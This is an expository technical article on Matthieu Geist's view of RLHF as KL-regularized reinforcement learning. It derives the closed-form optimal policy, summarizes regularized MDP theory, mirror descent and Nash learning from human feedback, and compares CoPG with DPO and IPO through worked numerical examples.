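# Matthieu Geist and the view of language model RLHF as KL-regularized reinforcement learning

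## What does RLHF optimize, and how does regularized reinforcement learning describe it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human judgments of its output. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers now apply it mostly to large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In its standard form, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores individual answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards, to change the language model so that its answers score higher.

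Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts away from a reference model, which is in most cases the same language model before reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert reports in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 measure this drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Lecture 10*, he says that developers of reasoning models, which learn from automatic checks of their answers, often dropped the penalty.

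In 2019, the applied mathematician Matthieu Geist and his co-authors Bruno Scherrer and Olivier Pietquin published a general theory of such penalties for sequential decision problems of any kind. Papers Geist later co-wrote at Google and Cohere treat RLHF as one instance of this theory, with the language model as the decision-maker and the KL penalty as the regularizer, the term that discourages extreme solutions.

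### Geist's career and the limits of attribution

Geist received his PhD in 2009 and became a full professor at the University of Lorraine in 2017. According to a 2021 biography, *Matthieu Geist*, his secondment to Google Brain in Paris began in September 2018, so the 2019 theory dates from his first year there. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023, and Geist co-wrote DeepMind's work on Nash learning from human feedback before moving to Cohere, which develops language models. By July 2025, *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) listed him at the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies machine learning to animal communication, with a footnote that he had done the work at Cohere. His Earth Species Project staff page, *Matthieu Geist*, lists him as Principal Scientist, on leave from Lorraine.

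The evidence for Geist's view of RLHF comes almost entirely from co-authored work. ML Anthology's *Geist, Matthieu* lists 80 publications, and the newest have between five and seventeen authors. In October 2020, Geist himself announced a two-hour tutorial, *Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, which would connect recent algorithms "through the lens of regularized approximate dynamic programming" and explain "theoretically why regularization works". That description summarizes his outlook fairly, but it predates his papers on language models and does not mention them. He is the last-listed author and a corresponding author of both Cohere papers used below. The last place usually goes to a senior researcher, so the papers probably reflect his thinking fairly well. But Pietquin co-wrote both of them and the 2019 theory, so "Geist's view" is shorthand for joint work.

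### The objective and its exact solution

Let x be a prompt and y a complete answer. The language model is a policy, written π(y|x): the probability that it produces y when given x. The reference policy is π_ref(y|x). With R(x,y) for the reward and a positive number β for the weight of the penalty, RLHF maximizes

J(π) = E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

E averages over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers.

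Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so one can merge them. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) write the objective as the average of a regularized reward, R(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, which introduced Cohere's CoPG method. At β = 0.5, an answer the trained model produces 20 times as often as the reference loses 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5 points. An answer it produces less often than the reference gains a little. As Lambert shows in code, the training program samples an answer, computes its log-probability under both models and subtracts one from the other.

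The best possible policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Then

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

= −β Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The quantity under π(y) in the last line is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) be their sum, and divide by it:

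π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only at π = π*.

The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The most useful way to read β is as the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt that multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by e, about 2.7. An answer with zero probability under the reference would stay at zero whatever its reward, but language models give every token at least some probability, so strictly this case does not arise.

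A developer cannot compute this formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 2, the model that Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned to write summaries, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That makes more than 10^450 answers of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a score. Z is also the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's answers, so a developer could estimate it from a sample. But when β is small, a few rare, high-scoring answers account for most of the average, and a sample will usually miss them. Even with an exact Z, drawing answers from π* would take a lot of computation. A language model picks one token at a time, and computing the correct probability of the first token requires a similar sum over all its continuations.

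Developers therefore approach π* by making small adjustments to the model's weights, and the formula still describes where those adjustments should end up. Z also cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and several later methods use this.

### A worked example with three answers

Flet-Berliac and colleagues test their method on a problem small enough to solve by hand. There are three possible answers, with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, one third each, and β = 0.5. Dividing the rewards by β gives 5, 4 and 2. The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, which add up to 210.4, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. (The factor of one third is the same for all three answers and drops out.)

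Doubling β to 1 halves the exponents, and the solution moves back toward the reference:

| Policy | Reward 2.5 | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 2.32 | 0.38 |
| Always the top answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.10 |

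The last row has the highest reward but not the highest objective. At β = 0.5, its objective is 2.50 − 0.55 = 1.95, compared with 2.13 for the optimum. At β = 1, its objective drops to 1.40, which is worse than not training at all (1.83).

The penalty has a similar effect in a real model. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, a Google paper that Geist co-wrote, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write news summaries that the article supports. The reward came from a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. They gave the reward a weight of 1 − α and the penalty a weight of α, which amounts to β = α/(1 − α). Before reinforcement learning, the classifier accepted 64% of the summaries. With α = 0.1 it accepted 95%, and with the stronger penalty, α = 0.2, it accepted 83%. Word overlap with the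 human-written summaries fell from 45.3 before training to 41.8 with the weak penalty and 44.8 with the strong one. The two trained models also differed in how randomly they sampled tokens, so the penalty does not account for the whole gap between them.

### The 2019 theory of regularized decision processes

Researchers used KL penalties on text models before there was a general theory of regularized reinforcement learning. Roit and colleagues credit their penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who fine-tuned sequence-generating models under KL control in 2017. By 2019, many reinforcement learning algorithms had a similar regularization term, often with a separate derivation for each and sometimes with no analysis. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin put these algorithms into one framework in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2019).

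A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, an agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ, below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value v(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total reward from s onward. Repeatedly applying the Bellman operator to any initial guess v converges to this value. The operator computes q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] for each action, then averages q over the policy's action probabilities.

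Geist and colleagues subtract one term from this operator, Ω(π(·|s)), where Ω is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches). One such function is the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, multiplied by β.

An ordinary agent that wants the highest value takes the maximum of q over actions. A regularized agent gets instead

Ω*(q) = max over π of [Σ_a π(a) q(a) − Ω(π)],

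which mathematicians call the Legendre-Fenchel transform of Ω. It behaves as a smoothed maximum. For the KL penalty it works out to β ln Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/β), which is the β ln Z from before with q in place of R. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5 it equals 2.13, between the plain average of the rewards (1.83) and their maximum (2.5). As β shrinks to zero it climbs to the maximum, and as β grows it sinks to the average. The gradient of the transform is the maximizing policy itself, so the closed form π* drops out as a special case. Other regularizers give other policies. The negative Tsallis entropy, for instance, leads to a rule named sparsemax, which can put a probability of exactly zero on poor actions.

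The new operators keep the main properties that the classical theory relies on, the most important being contraction. If two guesses v₁ and v₂ differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one application of the operator. For a fixed policy, this holds because Ω depends on the policy and not on v, so it cancels in the difference. For the smoothed maximum, the proof applies the policy that is best for the larger result to both guesses. Because γ is below 1, repeated application makes all guesses converge to a single fixed point, the optimal regularized value. The policy that is greedy for that value is optimal, and strong convexity makes it the only optimal one. An ordinary decision process can have several optimal policies because two actions can tie.

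Regularizing also changes the problem, so the new optimum generally earns less plain reward than the old one. If Ω always lies between L and U, Geist and colleagues prove that the loss from any state is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ). The three-answer example has only one decision, so the bound is simply U − L. The KL divergence from a uniform policy over three answers lies between 0 and ln 3, so the loss is at most β ln 3, about 0.55. The actual loss is 2.5 − 2.32, about 0.18.

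This guarantee is very weak for long texts. The largest possible KL divergence from a uniform reference policy over N answers is ln N, and N grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers 100 tokens long, ln N is about 1,037. At β = 0.06, the best setting for CoPG in the summarization experiment, the bound allows a loss of about 62 points of reward, while entire training runs changed the reward by only two or three points. A non-uniform reference policy loosens the bound further, because the largest divergence then depends on the probability of the least likely answer.

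The reference policy's behaviour gives a much stronger bound. Suppose that one in a thousand of its answers scores at least c. A policy that draws only from those answers has a KL divergence of ln 1000 and an average reward of at least c. The optimum π* must do at least as well on the objective, so its average reward is at least c − β ln 1000, which is c − 0.41 at β = 0.06. The penalty therefore lowers the average reward only a little if the reference model already produces good answers now and then, but lowers it a great deal if they are extremely rare.

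Practical algorithms only approximate these operators, and the 2019 paper analyzes how the errors propagate through the iterations. With a fixed regularizer, the resulting bound is the same as for unregularized methods. Geist and colleagues say this justifies the framework but doesn't explain why regularized algorithms work so well in practice. They suspect that less deterministic policies keep errors in check, but leave the question open. The fuller answer came from work on penalizing departures from the agent's previous policy. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) gives another reason to regularize. It shows that a regularized MDP is a particular case of a robust MDP with uncertain reward, where the agent prepares for the worst reward function in some set.

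Geist and colleagues acknowledge that others had already shown the contraction property for particular regularizers and had used the Legendre-Fenchel transform. Their paper generalized this work and added an error analysis that covers many algorithms at once. The paper was not needed to invent the RLHF objective.

### From states and actions to text

To apply the theory to a language model, Clavier and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. Transitions are deterministic, since each new token is added to the end of the text. The process stops at an end-of-text token or at a maximum length. If the reward model scores only complete answers, the reward is R(x,y) for the last token and zero for all the others.

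The penalty splits into one term per token. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Without discounting, the token-level objective and J(π) are therefore the same function.

Roit and colleagues conclude that the problem "is best viewed as a regularized MDP" and cite the 2019 theory. They explain that an ordinary decision process has a fixed reward function, but if the penalty is folded into the reward, the reward for a given token changes whenever the policy changes, because the log ratio contains π.

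One piece of that theory needs replacing. Contraction requires γ below 1, but discounting makes little sense for an answer that receives one score at the end. Clavier and colleagues use the finite length instead: they solve for the last token first and work backward, which allows γ = 1. The optimal choice of token has the familiar shape,

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/β),

where q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the smoothed maximum over whatever can follow.

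Writing the three answers as tokens shows how this works. Let the answer worth 2.5 be the tokens A C, the answer worth 1 be A D, and the answer worth 2 be the single token B. A uniform reference over answers then starts with A two thirds of the time. Working backward from the end, the smoothed maximum after A at β = 0.5 is 2.18, above the plain average of 1.75 because the policy can favor C. After B it is 2. Reweighting the first token gives A a probability of 0.74 and B 0.26. After A, the policy picks C with a probability of 0.953. Multiplying 0.74 by 0.953 gives the answer A C a probability of 0.705, the same as before.

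CoPG instead treats the whole answer as one action. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem, because no later states follow the action. This makes the algebra easy and leaves the intractable sum Z in one place. At the token level, each normalizing sum has only as many terms as the vocabulary, and a computer already handles sums of that size at every step. But the exact value of q still depends on every possible continuation, so ShiQ learns q approximately.

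The choice between the whole-answer and token-by-token descriptions depends mostly on the reward. If each answer gets only one score, the two have the same optimum. Clavier and colleagues object that the whole-answer description cannot represent rewards given partway through, such as credit for each correct step when a model calls software tools over several turns. The choice also depends on implementation. Roit and colleagues formulated their problem token by token but found training more stable when they summed the KL penalties and applied the total once per summary.

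## How is the KL penalty related to mirror descent and Nash learning?

Papers on reinforcement learning use "KL regularization" for two different penalties. A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy π_ref, as in the RLHF objective, changes which policy is optimal. A penalty for diverging from the policy's own previous version limits the size of each update without changing which policy is optimal. Such updates are a form of mirror descent, an optimization method from the early 1980s. RLHF often combines the two. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm many developers use for RLHF, keeps each update close to the policy that generated the latest batch of answers, while the penalty in the objective keeps the policy close to π_ref throughout training.

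### What happens when the reference moves

Suppose a developer solves the RLHF problem exactly, makes the solution the new reference, and solves the problem again with the same reward and the same β. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(R/β). The next round multiplies π₁ by the same factor, so π₂ ∝ π_ref exp(2R/β). After k rounds,

π_k ∝ π_ref exp(kR/β).

A single round with a penalty weight of β/k has the same solution. The developer has never touched β, yet the restraint relative to the original model is k times weaker. In the three-answer example, with β = 0.5 in every round, the policy changes like this:

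| Round | Equivalent β | Reward 2.5 | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | KL from original reference | KL from previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

After four rounds, the policy puts about 98% of its probability on the best answer. The drift is easy to miss because the KL divergence in the objective shrinks every round. By round four it is 0.01 and the penalty is almost zero, but the KL divergence from the original model is 1.01, close to the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. A developer who resets the reference during training should therefore also measure the KL divergence from the original model.

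### Mirror descent in the 2019 theory

In the second half of their 2019 paper, Geist and colleagues look for a way to reach the unpenalized optimum while still penalizing each step.

Ordinary gradient descent moves to the point that minimizes a linear approximation of the loss plus the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent at the current point. For the negative entropy, Σ π ln π, that gap is exactly the KL divergence. In the 2019 algorithm the action values q play the part of the gradient, with the sign reversed, and the new policy in each state is

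π_{k+1} = the π that maximizes Σ_a π(a) q_k(a) − D(π‖π_k).

If D is β times the KL divergence, this is the moving-reference rule from the table, except that the values q_k can change between rounds.

The full algorithm is called mirror descent modified policy iteration. It alternates this improvement step with m applications of the Bellman operator, which estimate the value of the new policy. With m = 1 it resembles value iteration, and with unlimited m it resembles policy iteration, which evaluates each policy fully before improving it. One version also subtracts the divergence during evaluation, and the other subtracts it only during improvement. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the 2015 forerunner of PPO, matches the second version with unlimited m and the KL divergence, except that it sets a hard limit on the divergence instead of subtracting a penalty.

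To find out what this caution costs, Geist and colleagues bound the regret, which adds up the gap between the optimal value and the current policy's value over all K iterations. The main step of the proof is easiest to see with a single decision. For any comparison policy π, the update satisfies

E_π[R] − E_{π_{k+1}}[R] ≤ β KL(π‖π_k) − β KL(π‖π_{k+1}).

When we sum this over the rounds, everything on the right cancels except the first and last terms. The total shortfall relative to always giving the best answer is at most β KL(π‖π_ref). In the three-answer example, this bound is β ln 3, or 0.55, regardless of the number of rounds. The actual shortfall over four rounds is 0.28.

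For sequential problems with exact values, the average gap over K iterations is at most

(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)² × (2γ‖v* − v₀‖ + D_max)/K,

where ‖v* − v₀‖ is the largest error of the initial guess in any state and D_max is the largest possible divergence from the initial policy. So the average gap shrinks like 1/K, whereas the classical bound for unregularized methods shrinks like γ^K, which is much faster. Part of this difference comes from the choice of measure, since an average over all iterations keeps counting the poor early policies. Geist and colleagues note that a regret bound for the classical method would look the same apart from the D_max term. They leave the convergence rate of the latest policy open, and suggest keeping the best policy found so far instead of the last one.

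### Why a slower approach can be more accurate

If the values were exact, there would be little reason to slow down. In practice an algorithm has to estimate q, and the 2019 bound adds up the sizes of the estimation errors, so an overestimate in one iteration cannot offset an underestimate in another. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) proved a bound in which errors offset each other. Geist was the last-listed author, and Scherrer and Pietquin were again co-authors.

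The mechanism follows from the same algebra as before. If every round multiplies the previous policy by exp(q/β), then after k rounds

π_k ∝ π_0 exp((q_0 + … + q_{k−1})/β).

The sum is k times the average of all the estimates so far, so a single bad estimate has little influence. A method that always acts on its latest estimate is exposed to the full error in that estimate. If the errors are independent and equally large, the average of 100 of them has one-tenth the standard deviation of a single error.

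Vieillard and colleagues also improve how the bound depends on the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Their bound multiplies the averaged error by the horizon, whereas classical bounds use the horizon squared. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 100 instead of 10,000. Some assumptions fail for neural networks, so they also run extensive experiments.

Their analysis also covers an algorithm with an additional entropy term, which is related to the fixed KL penalty in RLHF. The KL divergence from a fixed reference equals the negative entropy of the policy minus the average of ln π_ref(y), so a fixed KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β ln π_ref(y). The 2019 paper had left the combination of a fixed and a moving regularizer for later work.

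Whether the averaging helps in RLHF depends on where the errors come from. A reward model that developers train once and then freeze makes the same error every time it scores the same answer, so averaging over rounds doesn't reduce that error. Suppose the reward model in the three-answer example gives the worst answer a score of 3 instead of 1. If this happens in only one of the four rounds, the final policy still puts 98% on the best answer, but if it happens in all four, the policy puts 98% on the worst. A single round at β = 0.5 with the same error would put only 67% on the worst answer.

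Some of the noise in RLHF varies from round to round. Each batch contains a different random sample of answers, token-level methods keep re-estimating their values, and some developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons. Averaging can reduce these errors. A moving reference only delays the effect of a constant error, so any lasting restraint has to come from the fixed reference.

### Nash learning from human feedback

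Geist's next major use of these ideas was in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024). A team mostly at Google DeepMind trained a language model to win comparisons against other policies rather than to maximize a fixed reward. The paper marks nine of its eighteen authors, including Geist, as equal contributors.

The method starts with a preference model, P(y ≻ y′|x), which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x. A standard reward model can also give such a probability through the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores. But scores always rank the answers, and a group's preferences may not form a ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of people. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, the last prefers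 C to B, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. Across the whole population, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability two thirds.

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the group that prefers B to A is slightly smaller than the others, the reward model ranks A highest, and a policy that maximizes reward always answers A. If the group is slightly larger, the policy switches entirely to B. In both cases, the Nash equilibrium, the policy that no other policy beats on average, gives each answer about one third of the time. Munos and colleagues consider this more faithful to a divided population.

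But the example leaves out the KL penalty, and adding it removes most of the contrast. If that group's share is one percentage point below a third, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs gives scores that differ by only about 0.02. With a uniform reference and β = 0.5, the RLHF policy would then produce the three answers 34%, 33% and 33% of the time.

Reward and preference can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In one example, three answers have scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and a constraint forces the policy to give the first answer twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two answers gives the highest average reward, 0.73. The third answer alone earns only 0.69, yet it wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture. Raising an already high score keeps increasing the average reward, but it adds little to a win probability that is already near 1.

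Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to depend less on its training data than a reward model does. When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the score a reward model gives an answer depends partly on which other answers it was compared with in training. A preference model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y to y′ would not depend on this with unlimited data and a perfect fit, but they concede that it may still do so somewhat when the data is finite.

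### The regularized game

The game needs a KL penalty too, both to keep the policy near a known model and because the preference model is more reliable on answers like those it has seen. Munos and colleagues write the penalty weight as τ and subtract a penalty from each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π′‖π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Its form follows from the closed-form solution for RLHF. Against a fixed opponent π′, the first player faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward of an answer is its probability of beating π′. At equilibrium the policy is the best response to itself, so

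π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

The regularized theory therefore still describes the solution, but π* now appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm has to search for it. With ordinary mirror descent, the policies can circle around the equilibrium as each player adapts to the other, much as players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to whatever beats the last move. In many such methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of storage space.

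Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to make the latest policy converge. Each step begins with a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size. The new policy is then

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The mixture, which combines a fixed and a moving reference, is both the opponent and the policy to which the update must stay close. The effect is easier to see with a fixed reward R in place of the probability of winning. Starting from π_ref, t steps with a constant η give a policy proportional to π_ref exp(cR/τ), where c = 1 − (1 − ητ)^t. As t grows, c levels off at 1, and the policy approaches the optimum under the fixed penalty. Without the pull toward π_ref, the exponent would be tηR and would grow without limit, as in the table above.

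Ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game uses the same mixture in its penalty but plays against the current policy itself. Another algorithm with that update, MTPO, also has a proof that the latest policy converges, but its speed depends on the smallest nonzero probability that the reference gives to any answer. For long texts this probability is astronomically small. The guarantee for Nash-MD doesn't depend on it. With step sizes that shrink over time, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the policy after T steps is at most

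8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The paper's experiments used a very light penalty weight, τ = 0.008. At that weight, a difference of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of winning multiplies the odds between two answers by e. After the experiments' 10,000 steps, the bound on the policy's distance from the equilibrium is 12.5. A policy at that distance could give the equilibrium's typical answers less than 1/250,000 of the probability they have at equilibrium. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million steps, and halving τ would quadruple that number.

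### The summarization experiment

These figures apply to an exact algorithm that stores a probability for every answer. For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy-gradient version, and they cite the 2019 theory for the regularized gradient. The current model generates one answer, the mixture generates another, and the preference model compares them. The update makes the current model's answer more likely if its chance of winning, minus one half, exceeds τ times the log ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the reference.

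This version differs from the theory in several ways. It takes one gradient step instead of solving for the best new policy, as Nash-MD would. The mixture weight is set independently of τ. Sampling whole answers from a geometric mixture would require an intractable sum, so the program mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

In the experiment, the models learned to summarize Reddit posts. Each run started from the same supervised model, which was also the reference. A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries. The best Nash-MD model, with a mixture weight of 0.125 on the reference, beat the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play, with no reference in the mixture, beat the baseline 48.9% of the time, and training against the fixed reference alone did so 14.8% of the time, which supports the use of a mixed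 opponent.

The evidence that Nash learning beats RLHF is much weaker. The 59.8% is the highest figure among twelve Nash variants. Mixture weights of 0.25 and 0.375 gave 51.9% and 56.1%, and this uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs matter. The RLHF model also did slightly better against the original supervised model, winning 99.0% of comparisons to Nash-MD's 98.2%. Munos and colleagues write that the goal is "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". The two methods rely on different learned models of preference, so a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of those models. The team also had not tuned each algorithm separately.

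### Later algorithms

Later work has tried to find the equilibrium faster and with less computation. In May 2025, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues proposed Nash Mirror Prox in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*. It builds on the proximal point method, which solves a series of easier games, each with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous solution. Mirror Prox approximates each solution with two best-response steps.

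The revised paper, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicitly separates the roles of two anchors. The reference policy is a fixed anchor that determines the equilibrium, and the previous solution is a moving anchor that stabilizes the path toward it. If the weight on the moving anchor is ten times the weight on the fixed one, the main term of the error bound shrinks by a factor of 1.05 per round, so about 142 rounds reduce it a thousandfold. Under the Nash-MD bound, the same reduction requires multiplying the number of steps by a thousand. But each round requires solving a separate game, and the error in that solution enters the bound divided by the square of the penalty weight, so light penalties are a problem here too.

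Tiapkin and colleagues tested a practical version, Nash Prox, whose moving anchor is a running average of the model's own weights. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and used a larger Gemma model to judge the answers. Nash Prox won 56.3% of the time against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, two methods that train directly on comparisons between answers. Both margins are small but statistically significant. They left out Nash-MD because sampling from the geometric mixture was too slow, taking an estimated 1,000 or so GPU-hours per configuration.

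*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) instead improves stability with an optimistic method, which adds a prediction of the next gradient to each update and so dampens the circling.

The possible gain over RLHF from any of these algorithms depends on how far human preferences depart from a ranking. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure this departure as the distance between a pairwise utility and the nearest sum of two separate functions, one for each answer. They prove that a form of mirror descent approaches the Nash equilibrium exponentially fast, at a rate set by this distance. However, choosing the right step size requires knowing the distance, which is hard to compute. When the distance is zero, the Nash and RLHF solutions coincide. It is zero under the Bradley-Terry model if the utility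 is the log odds of winning. Munos and colleagues use the probability of winning instead, so the two solutions match only approximately, and most closely when the scores are close together.

Koriyama and Liang also question whether a Nash policy is the right goal. It is optimized against the worst opponent, which makes it more pessimistic than reward maximization, and they doubt that this is always appropriate for a model with no real opponent. They argue for their own alternative, but one of their results applies directly to Nash learning. They study an iteration in which each new policy is the regularized best response to the previous one. If preferences are close to a ranking, the first step is nearly the same as RLHF with each answer's average advantage over the reference model's answers as the reward. The second step adds most of the correction for cyclic preferences, and further steps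 change little.

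## How do Geist's reward-based methods compare with DPO?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. It needs no reward model and no new samples from the model. CoPG and ShiQ, the methods Geist co-wrote at Cohere, also learn from stored answers, but they use numerical rewards. All three methods start from the closed-form solution π*. Taking its logarithm and solving for the reward gives

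R(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Subtracting the same equation for another answer y′ removes Z:

R(y) − R(y′) = β [ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − ln(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′))].

Let Δ be the bracket with π* replaced by the trained policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when βΔ equals the reward gap for every pair of answers. The methods differ mainly in what they use as the reward gap.

### What a better/worse label leaves out

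DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. Replacing the reward gap with βΔ gives a probability that depends only on the policy and the reference. If y is the preferred answer, DPO minimizes

−ln σ(βΔ).

Identity preference optimization (IPO), by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, instead pulls βΔ toward a constant, and CoPG pulls it toward the actual difference in reward:

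IPO: (1/2 − βΔ)²

CoPG: (R(y) − R(y′) − βΔ)².

The table uses the three-answer example to show what information the labels leave out. It gives the policy that minimizes each loss at β = 0.5, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common. "Fixed" labels always favor the answer with the higher reward, while "noisy" labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Method and labels | Reward 2.5 | Reward 2 | Reward 1 |
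|---|---|---|---|
| CoPG, actual rewards | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| DPO, noisy labels | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| DPO, fixed labels | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, noisy labels | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.223 |
| IPO, fixed labels | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |

DPO finds the optimum from noisy labels because how often one answer beats another depends on the gap between their rewards. The best answer beats the middle one 62% of the time and the worst one 82% of the time. With fixed labels, the better answer always wins, so DPO's loss keeps falling as Δ grows, and the policy moves toward always giving the top answer, whatever the value of β. IPO's constant target prevents this, but the target is the same for small and large reward gaps. Rewards of 2.5, 2.4 and 1 would produce the same fixed labels, although the optimal policy would then give the three answers 54%, 44% and 3% of the time.

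### How CoPG learns from stored answers

An ordinary policy gradient samples an answer from the current policy and makes it more or less likely, in proportion to its regularized reward minus a baseline b. The update is

(R_β(y) − b) ∇ln π(y), where R_β(y) = R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

When answers are freshly sampled from the policy, the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero. That average is generally not zero on stored answers, so the baseline affects the result of training. The traditional correction, importance sampling, weights each answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under whatever produced the data. These ratios can become very large as the policy changes, and the denominator is unknown for answers that people wrote.

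CoPG uses the regularized reward of the other answer in the pair as the baseline. At the optimum, R_β(y) equals β ln Z for every answer, so the two rewards cancel and the update is zero no matter where the answers came from. Other baselines leave a nonzero update there. In the three-answer example, where β ln Z is 2.13, an update with no baseline would still reinforce every stored answer with a weight of 2.13, and the most common answers in the data would gain the most. With the policy's average reward of 2.32 as the baseline, the update would suppress them instead.

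Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs in which the worst answer made up 70% of one side and 90% of the other. CoPG reached the optimum. The policy gradient without a baseline performed worse than the untrained policy, and the version with the average-reward baseline converged to a biased solution.

IPO, trained on Bradley-Terry labels, also converged to a biased solution, but most of the bias comes from running it at the same β. Its targets are differences in the chance of winning, which are much smaller than the differences in reward. At β = 0.5, IPO should converge to near 42%, 35% and 22%, which is 0.15 below the best possible objective value. At β = 0.11, it would converge to near 67%, 29% and 4%, about 0.001 below the best. So the test shows that β means something different in IPO, but it doesn't show that IPO can't find a good policy here.

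The proof that CoPG has π* as its only solution requires the data to cover every answer that the reference model can produce, which no real dataset does. If the data contained only the best and worst of the three answers, CoPG would correctly set the odds between them to about 20 to 1, but it could give the middle answer any probability. DPO and IPO have the same weakness, since their losses also depend only on Δ. In practice, the probabilities of answers missing from the data depend on how the network generalizes, and fitting the pairs better may not help. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, found that wider gaps in likelihood between better and worse answers did not necessarily improve performance.

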